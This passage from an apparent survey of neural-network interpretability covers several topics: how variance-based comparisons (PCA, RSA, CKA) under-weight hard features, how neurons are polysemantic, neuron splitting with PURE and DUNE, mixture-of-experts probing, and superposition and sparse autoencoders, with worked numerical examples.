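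Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer, and the hard feature only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. The network can still use the hard feature because a classifier can give a large weight to a small difference in activation. The variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on it.

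Many common analyses treat variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top components, the inputs clustered clearly by the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence. Similarly, a regression that predicts the activations from the easy feature alone would explain more than half of their variance, and including the hard feature would add only about 5 percentage points. A model of the network that left out half of its task could therefore look nearly complete.

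Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave the most misleading results. Lampinen and colleagues used it to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

A small calculation with four stimuli, one for each combination of the two features, shows why. If the easy feature contributes ten times as much squared distance as the hard one, the squared distance between two stimuli is 10 when they differ only in the easy feature, 1 when they differ only in the hard feature, and 11 when they differ in both. These distances have a correlation of 0.996 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and −0.42 with those of a network that represents only the hard one.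 If both features contributed equally, both correlations would be 0.5. The correlation of −0.42 is close to the −0.5 between the two single-feature networks, so RSA barely detects that a network with both features shares the hard feature with the hard-only network.

### Why hard features vary less

Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Making a feature more common in the training data also increased its share.

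The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, two hidden units are enough to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In network A, one unit detects that only the first input is 1, the other detects that only the second is 1, and the output adds the two activations. In network B, one unit detects that at least one input is 1, the other detects that both are 1, and the output subtracts the second activation from the first.

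| Inputs | XOR | Hidden units, network A | Hidden units, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Network A has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but separates the two inputs in the middle rows. Network B does the reverse. The squared distances of the two networks have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible score, although both networks compute the same function. No transformation can turn one set of activations into the other, because each network discards information that the other retains. A large network can also combine several such solutions, spreading the hard feature thinly over many directions.

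This may explain why networks trained only on hard features sometimes looked more similar to networks trained on easier features than to other networks trained on the same hard features.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar effects in transformers and convolutional networks, and with different training methods. They doubt that a new score would solve the problem. Cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, led to similar biases, and ignoring variance would create a different bias. Only two directions in the small network's last hidden layer can affect its two answers, so a score that weighted all directions equally would mostly reflect irrelevant ones.

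Changing the activations and observing the output provides better evidence, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change. The experiment can therefore confirm that a feature matters without revealing features those methods missed. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour. In their experiment, this would make it easy to notice that the strong feature did not account for half of the answers.

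### Removing scale and duplicates before comparing

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic about comparing networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, they argue that two networks that solve the same hard task must have much in common, and that RSA and CKA can miss what they share because these measures are sensitive to details that don't affect the computation.

Copies of units are one such detail. Suppose two networks use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. Network A has M copies of the unit for feature 1 and one unit for feature 2, and network B has the reverse. If the next layer divides its weights among the copies, both networks compute exactly the same function. But Yamins and Nayebi show that their CKA score is

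CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 1 with one copy of each unit, 0.6 with three copies and about 0.2 with ten, and it approaches zero as M grows. Scaling has a similar effect. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, but the unit then counts four times as much in a squared distance.

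As a remedy, they propose canonicalisation, which converts both networks to a standard form before comparing them. In the simplest version, the researcher merges duplicates, removes units that have no net effect, and rescales every remaining unit to the same length over the stimuli, so that each distinct unit counts equally. In the example, each feature then counts once in both networks, and they score 1. Another version weights each unit by its size and by how strongly the next layer uses it. This retains some information about the unit's importance to the computation, which plain variance does not provide.

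Yamins and Nayebi prove that the canonical score is exactly 1 under three conditions. A linear map, possibly with a constant added, must convert one network's activations into the other's, at the layer being compared and at the next one. After the clean-up, every unit must be necessary, which they call minimality. The inputs must also vary enough to expose each unit's nonlinearity. If the linear maps are only approximate, the score approaches 1 as their errors shrink.

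They also argue that the linear maps should be expected. If two minimal networks match at their final layer, the match extends back through the earlier layers, except for rare settings of the weights. This assumes that training does not favour those settings.

Yamins and Nayebi support the claim about linear maps with a study of networks like AlexNet, trained from different random initial weights. Linear maps between the same layers of two such networks were fairly accurate before each nonlinearity and much less accurate after it. For canonicalisation they offer only proofs, and they leave it to future work to test whether it makes scores agree better on real networks. They cite an earlier comparison of many models with brain data, in which RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of only 0.64. Duplicates and scaling could account for such disagreements, but so could uneven sampling of the brain.

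Canonicalisation can't correct for which units were recorded. If a layer has four equally strong patches with unrelated distance patterns, a recording from one patch has an RSA score of 0.5 against the whole layer, however many units it includes. Researchers can correct for uneven sampling if they know how likely they were to record each unit, but rescaling can't recover a patch that nobody recorded or separate units that a voxel has averaged in unknown proportions. Voxel data still need a measurement model like the one for AlexNet.

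Canonicalisation also seems unlikely to solve the problem of easy and hard features. The two XOR networks fail its first condition, because no linear map connects them. This does not contradict the proofs, since the networks agree only on four isolated inputs and can differ everywhere in between. With richer inputs, such alternatives should be rare among minimal networks. Whether trained networks are close to minimal is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi suggest only that the task often requires more than a tiny share of a layer's units, and perhaps a moderate or high share. One of their reasons is that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added units are useful. They acknowledge that measuring the share would take experiments such as removing units and retraining narrower networks.

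Even where the conditions hold, the score counts units rather than features. If eight units respond to the easy feature in slightly different ways, they are not duplicates, so the easy feature still counts eight times. Rescaling a unit that responds to both features multiplies both contributions by the same factor, so the easy feature still accounts for most of that unit's variance.

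## One neuron with several meanings

To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. They ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by how strongly each one activated the neuron. The top questions were about the meaning of particular songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

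They then ranked 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia by the same neuron, without changing the model. This time the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list had its own clear pattern.

### Naming a neuron from its top examples

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712 sentences. They represented each sentence by BERT's 768 final activations at a special token that precedes the text. For a given neuron and dataset, they picked the ten sentences with the highest activation, and two people independently judged whether the ten had something in common. The same two people also judged lists that came from a random direction in activation space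 instead of a neuron, and lists of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators therefore did not imagine the patterns in the top-ranked lists, although some found patterns far more readily than others. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. So a list of a neuron's top examples that convincingly share a concept is poor evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that concept.

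Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways a concept can be laid out in activation space. A global concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become steadily more common, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies. Sentences with a local concept form a cluster, and there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

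Local concepts can produce a pattern in any direction. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along an arbitrary direction often come from the same cluster and resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for lists with a pattern than for lists without one (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). The four datasets also occupy different regions, so each has a different cluster at its edge, and a linear classifier can tell the datasets apart with high accuracy.

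Global directions seem to exist, but they are rare. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs. Only about 1.6% had the same trend in all four datasets, though this is still far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the trends were unrelated. The tokens with the most consistent trends included quotation marks and common verbs such as "can" and "is".

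### Why the list depends on the dataset

A list of top examples is a pooled measurement, because it summarises a neuron's response to a whole dataset by taking the maximum. It is even more sensitive than a mean to the composition of the dataset. Suppose song questions make up 1% of a large dataset and each activate a neuron at 5, while the other sentences average 1 and never exceed 4. The top ten examples are then all song questions. Removing them from the dataset lowers the neuron's mean activation only from 1.04 to 1, but changes every example in the list.

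A few unusual sentences can appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues excluded these outliers.

Merging the datasets would not solve the problem either. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of the top ten sentences between pairs of datasets and found that the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one dataset's top ten activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other dataset, so a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one dataset. Separate lists for each dataset are more informative, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

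### Sorting the inputs

Even within one dataset, a neuron can respond to several kinds of input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) addressed this in a network similar to AlexNet in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Researchers often visualise an image neuron by starting from random pixels and adjusting them to raise its activation. For a neuron that detects grocery stores, this can blend shelves of fruit with a shopfront, because the procedure isn't restricted to one kind of image.

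Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images that activate a neuron before adjusting any pixels. For each image, they recorded the 4,096 activations of a whole layer and compressed them to two dimensions. They then sorted the images into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the pixel adjustment from that average. For the grocery store neuron, this produced separate pictures of produce, a cashier and the front of the shop. Neurons in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, while those in later layers responded to increasingly different images.

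Clustering the inputs does not show whether a neuron has several meanings or one broad meaning. One neuron responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They tried two other methods but could not determine whether the neuron was a true mixture. They also chose the number of clusters by hand and described finding the true number as an open question.

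Another difficulty is that a layer's activations reflect everything in an image, including things that don't affect the neuron in question. In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues instead clustered the causes of a neuron's activation. For each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most, they multiplied the activation of every unit in the layer below by the neuron's sensitivity to that unit, which gave a list of how much each unit contributed. If the neuron responds to dogs and mazes for different reasons, the two kinds of image should have different lists.

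They tested this on ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, and usually divided each neuron's images into two clusters. In one case, this separated lipsticks from boars. They measured the separation by using CLIP, another image model, to compare the similarity of images within and between clusters. Clustering by contributions gave a clearer separation than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. For example, a neuron for vegetation on the horizon responds to the same thing with or without a boat in the picture, but the boat changes the layer's other activations.

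PURE assigns each image to a "virtual" neuron but leaves the network unchanged, so there is no new unit that a researcher could switch off. Because it puts each image in only one cluster, it treats the images as a mixture of groups, and no cluster properly fits an image with both a dog and a maze.

### Splitting the neuron itself

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into real units. Their method relies on the fact that a neuron's input is already a sum. If the units in the layer below have activations q₁, q₂ and so on, the neuron first computes

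z = Σ wⱼqⱼ + b

where wⱼ is the weight on unit j and b is a constant called the bias. Many neurons then pass z through a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, to give their output. The method splits z in four steps.

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. For the image model DINOv2, an input is one patch of an image, and Bağcı and colleagues used the top 400,000, which is far more than the ten sentences in the BERT study.
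2. For each input, calculate the contributions wⱼqⱼ and scale the list to length 1. After scaling, two inputs look alike if they activate the neuron through the same lower units, even if one does so more strongly.
3. Cluster the lists. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters from the data and can leave ambiguous inputs out. Average the lists in each cluster and scale the average to length 1 again.
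4. Create one subunit per cluster and divide the original weights among them. If a lower unit contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters stand out together, their subunits share it equally, and if none do, all the subunits share it. Divide the bias in proportion to the average share of the weights that each subunit received.

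The threshold for "clearly more" is a number ρ between 0 and 1. A cluster gets the whole weight if its average contribution, multiplied by ρ, is still larger than every other cluster's, ignoring signs. For each neuron, the method tries 20 values of ρ and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both with weight 1, and no bias. Cars produce the input activations (9, 1) and cats produce (1, 9), so the first input supplies 90% of the total for cars and the second supplies 90% for cats. The neuron's activation is 10 in both cases, so only the contributions of the individual inputs distinguish cars from cats. Scaled to length 1, these contributions are (0.99, 0.11) for cars and (0.11, 0.99) for cats.

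With ρ = 0.5, the first input clearly belongs to cars because half of 0.99 is more than 0.11. The second belongs to cats. The car subunit gets the weights (1, 0), and the cat subunit gets (0, 1).

| Image | Inputs | Car subunit | Cat subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (9, 1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | (1, 9) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Both, if the inputs add up | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

An image with both a car and a cat now activates both subunits. Assigning the image to a single cluster could not show this. But the separation is incomplete, because the car subunit still has an activation of 1 on cats. The method divides the neuron by input, and each input may itself be mixed. If cars and cats both reached the neuron through the first input alone, their scaled contributions would be identical, and the method could not separate them.

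### What exact recovery guarantees

The subunits always add up to z because the parts of each divided weight add up to the original weight. If a nonlinearity is applied to each subunit separately, the sum may not match the original neuron's output. Suppose the neuron in the example also has a bias of −4 and a ReLU. The bias is divided equally, so a car gives the subunits values of 7 and −1. Their sum is 6, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, as in the original neuron. Applying a ReLU to each subunit first would turn the −1 into 0 and make the sum 7.

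The sum therefore has to come before the nonlinearity, and the subunits must be allowed negative values. In their main tests, Bağcı and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the last linear step of a block, whose outputs go into the residual stream without another nonlinearity. They have not yet extended the method to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

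Exact recovery also doesn't show that the split is meaningful, because any division of the weights, even a random one, passes this test. Bağcı and colleagues compared the clusters with random splits, which scored substantially worse on all three interpretability measures, so the clusters do add information.

The table shows their main results for the last layer of DINOv2. All the methods except the original neurons had eight times as many units as the layer. Coherence is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's actual activations on held-out images and those predicted from a single concept. The win rate is how often three AI judges found a unit's top nine images more coherent than those of a unit from another method. The last column gives the share of the layer's variance that each method preserves.

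| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Win rate | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8% | 100% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1% | 57.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, archetypal | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8% | 84.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, matching pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9% | 100% |

DUNE has the highest coherence and predictability. It also keeps the network's classification accuracy at 84.3%, while the other three methods in the table that replace the neurons lower it by 1.4 to 6 points. Its advantage in predictability over the archetypal autoencoder is small and does not hold for every network. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE raised predictability only from 18.2 to 18.5, while one sparse autoencoder reached 33.0.

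Coherence and the win rate both rely on top examples, the kind of evidence that misled people about BERT. Predictability also covers weak activations. Bağcı and colleagues built the subunits from training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and scored them on other ImageNet photographs, so none of these scores shows whether a subunit would keep its apparent meaning on medical scans or drawings.

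An intervention experiment provides stronger evidence. Bağcı and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, omit one object from its description without losing the others. They asked, for example, whether there was a cake in the image, identified the subunits that supported the answer "Yes", and set them to zero. At the best setting, this removed the object from 69% of descriptions and retained 56% of the other objects. The best setting for any of the sparse autoencoders removed the object from 53% and retained 60% of the others, and the best for the original neurons removed it from 55% and retained 41%. The subunits are thus more specific than the original neurons, but setting them to zero still removed nearly half of the other objects.

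The results in language models were mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, DUNE split a neuron that responded to both web styling and conversational prose into 24 subunits. Some sparse autoencoders scored higher than DUNE on three of the four interpretability tests under the standard rules. One reason is that DUNE's subunits are rarely inactive, and these tests can count even a weak response as active. When Bağcı and colleagues counted only activations above 25% of a unit's maximum, DUNE came first on one of the three. Its rank also varied between tests in another layer and another model.

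Since the method treats each neuron separately, several neurons may each get a subunit for the same concept. Merging these duplicates would shorten the list of units, but the sum would no longer be exact.

### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers often attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which features share dimensions, and some architectures might reduce the need for this sharing. In a dense transformer, every token passes through all the neurons in a layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of these neurons into groups called experts, and a small router network sends each token to only a few experts. The neurons in each expert therefore receive a narrower range of tokens.

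Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense designs in 12 language models, using 58 concepts from grammar, program code, LaTeX and ordinary text. They trained probes that read from 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has not spread it over many neurons. With a single neuron, probes on experts often scored close to their maximum, while probes on dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as the probes read more neurons.

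The difference does not seem to come from size alone. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token also had better single-neuron probes. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

Three features of the test may favour the experts. Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. This could also make the scores hard to compare, because the F1 score they used depends on how common the concept is in the sample. F1 combines the share of concept tokens that a probe detects with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced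 sample, but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens sent to the expert have the concept and the sample isn't rebalanced. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave them more chances to find a good neuron in models with many experts.

Third, the probe tests whether one neuron is enough to detect a concept, not whether the neuron responds to anything else. A neuron that responds to closing brackets and to a rare French word could detect brackets almost perfectly, because the French word would hardly ever occur in the test. The results are good evidence that concepts are more concentrated in experts, at least on the tokens those experts receive, but weaker evidence that each neuron has only one meaning.

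Herbst and colleagues go further and propose whole experts as units of interpretation. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Another study from 2026 argues instead that experts remain polysemantic and that the specialization is in the path a token takes through them. On that view, averaging an expert's activity over all its tokens would still mix different uses, so researchers would first have to sort the tokens by path.

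## Three features in two neurons

In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature also includes part of others. With three features and two neurons, this effect can be calculated by hand.

### Small networks with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, which is its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list through a hidden layer with only m units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

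h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, so h is an additive mixture of the directions of all active features. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction. The bias b and the ReLU can then remove some of the interference from other features. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

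L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, a network with m hidden units learns the m most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. In networks with 20 features and 5 hidden units, Elhage and colleagues made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the networks represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, using overlapping directions. The overlap began among the less important features and eventually reached the most important.

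The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently active with probability p. The network can reserve the unit for feature 1, with W = [1, 0], or let both features share it, with W = [1, −1], so that a positive activation h means feature 1 and a negative h means feature 2. Sharing fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average error for equally important features. The error is p if the network drops one feature and 2p² if the features share the unit, so sharing is better when p is below one half.

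This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of Ip and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². For I = 0.1, sharing has the lower loss only when p is below about 0.09. At that point the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1], because the losses of two different solutions cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They also found sharp boundaries in trained networks between settings where the second feature was missing, shared the unit with the first, or was the only feature the unit represented.

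Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied how much sharing can help in a nearly identical network, with an odd power in place of the ReLU and all features equally important. With a cubic function and more than m³ very sparse features, the best overlapping solution lowers the loss by an amount proportional to pm³, compared with pm for the best solution without overlap.

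### Three directions at 120 degrees

Three equally important and equally sparse features fit into two neurons as an equilateral triangle. Their directions are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. With no bias, the readout for a feature is therefore its own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. The table shows the results when each active feature has strength 1.

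| Active features | Neurons | Readouts for 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, all the interference is negative, and dropping the negative values recovers the feature exactly. With two equally strong features, the readout gives the right pair at half strength. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.2, the readouts are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, so dropping the negative values also removes the weaker feature. With all three active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero. The neurons are then in the same state as when nothing is active, so no decoder can recover the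 features.

The first neuron's activation is −0.5 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is active alone, and only the second neuron distinguishes them. An activation of 0.5 in the first neuron could mean feature 1 at half strength or features 1 and 2 together.

The harm from these collisions depends on how often they happen. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of the inputs, that share rises to 57%.

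Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's direction by the total squared overlap of all the features with it, including its overlap with itself. This gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, for each feature in the triangle and one half for each in an opposite pair. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the values clustered at such fractions, including three quarters for tetrahedra and two fifths for pentagons. They suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy model. The model's features were independent, and Shi and colleagues note that correlated features can form clusters and circles instead.

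### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even if the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so a linear readout recovers every combination exactly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each feature with its own axis.

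A neuron can also come to represent several features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but whose random starting weights drew several features towards the same neuron. Noise or a penalty on activity during training can then keep them there.

Noise may make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, can lead a network to copy each feature to several neurons, so that each neuron carries more features. Yet Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout lowered the estimated number of features per neuron. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. They estimated the number of features as e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.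 This estimate equals 100 if 100 latents share the activation equally, and its accuracy depends on how well the autoencoder's latents match the network's features.

Other codes do not assign one direction to each feature. Some language models represent days of the week as points on a circle. Each axis of the circle's plane responds to several days, but the plane may represent one circular property instead of seven separate features. This interpretation is contested. Shi and colleagues point out that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated features that each have their own direction.

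A compositional code represents each item with a combination of neuron activations. For example, three neurons could represent eight countries numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, with one digit per neuron. Each neuron would then be active for four countries that might have nothing else in common. If the next layer uses the three digits separately, the network has three features in three dimensions and needs no superposition, although a researcher who assumed one feature per country would count eight.

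Demonstrating superposition in a trained model would require showing that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence. In the early layers of a language model, single neurons responded to both a compound word and unrelated word sequences, while the sum of three neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. The study did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

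### Finding the directions by sparsity

Researchers can inspect W in the toy models, but in a real network they record only h and have to estimate both the directions and the amounts. This problem has no unique answer without further assumptions. PCA and standard independent component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so neither can find all three features in two neurons. Sparse dictionary learning allows more directions than dimensions but assumes that each observation uses only a few of them.

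In the triangle, suppose only one feature is active at a time, and all three occur equally often with the same range of strengths. The activations then lie on three rays from the origin. Any two directions that don't lie on one line can be combined to reproduce every point exactly, if their coefficients can be negative. PCA can't favor one pair of directions over another, because the variance is the same in every direction.

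With three directions and non-negative amounts, the true directions need only one amount per observation. A dictionary rotated by 10 degrees also reproduces every point exactly, but it needs two directions for each. For example, feature 1 at strength 1 becomes 1.09 of one direction plus 0.20 of another, so the amounts add up to 1.29 instead of 1. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but a penalty on the amounts favours the true directions.

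Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this approach, known as sparse coding, in 1996 as a model of how the visual cortex might encode natural images. Shi and colleagues describe a later application to language models that used one vector per word. Under certain assumptions about how text is generated, the vector of an ambiguous word such as "bank" is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Each occurrence of the word has one sense, so the occurrences form a mixture of groups, but the word's vector is an additive mixture of the senses. Sparse coding recovered the senses from the word vectors.

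A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same with a small neural network:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The encoder, with weights E and bias b, estimates how much of each latent is present. The decoder multiplies these amounts by the latents' directions, which are the columns of D, and adds a constant vector c. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with λ setting the balance. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions. The researcher chooses the number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of dimensions.

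The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If a single latent should have strength 1, the loss for an estimate z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE would give 0.9. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead.

### When only one dictionary fits

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that sparsity determines the dictionary under three conditions.

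- Every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the n directions, with non-negative amounts.
- No combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out. Its length must be at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of amounts.
- Every set of k features occurs together, with enough variety in the features' relative strengths.

If the conditions hold, no other dictionary with the same n and k fits the data exactly, apart from changes of order. No dictionary can fit the data with fewer than k directions per observation, and one with fewer than n directions in total needs at least 2k for some observations. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use k or more directions per observation. The triangle meets the second condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because its three directions can cancel out.

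Peng and colleagues illustrate the third condition with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two together. To describe a tree alone, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so the invented vocabulary saves nothing over "tree" and "sidewalk". But if the two always occurred together, there would be no way to separate them using the data.

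Peng and colleagues also prove an approximate result for dictionaries that are too small. Under suitable conditions on the data and the sparsity setting, such a dictionary recovers the most common features in its training data, and a larger one adds rarer features. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on the composition of its training data, but SAEs of different sizes should share many latents.

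They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors. In SAEs with about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while usually none of the PCA directions matched, and never more than 15%. These results support the prediction of stability, but they are weaker evidence that the shared latents are the model's own features, since the same training method could make the same mistake on different data.

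### How wide a layer needs to be

Even if the directions are known, the layer must be wide enough for a decoder to separate the active features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove nearly matching upper and lower limits on the width a linear readout needs. They require an error below ε for every possible set of k active features. With k sources of interference, keeping each overlap between directions below ε/k is enough. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow with k². A width proportional to k² log n is enough to store n features, and no arrangement can do much better. Because this width grows only with the logarithm of n, a layer can store a huge number of features if few are active at once.

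Sparse optimization, which searches for the amounts with the smallest total that reproduce h exactly, needs less width than a linear readout. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees exact recovery at a width proportional to k log(n/k) if the directions are suitable. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for sparse optimization but quadruples it for a linear readout.

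The two decoders also give different results in the triangle. When features 1 and 2 are active, the non-negative amounts of the three features that reproduce (0.5, 0.87) are 1 + c, 1 + c and c, for any c ≥ 0. Minimizing the total sets c to 0, which gives both features at full strength, whereas the ReLU readout gave them at half strength.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not greatly reduce the width required to guarantee that it works for every combination of features. A nonlinear readout can still do much better on average, because combinations that are rare count for little. For two features sharing one unit, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU explains 95% if each feature is active 5% of the time, since both are then rarely active at once. This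 example also shows that a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the network represents well.

The requirement for linear readouts is similarly milder in typical cases. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one given set of active features and random directions. Interference then has random signs and partly cancels, so its total grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, a sufficient width is

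m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

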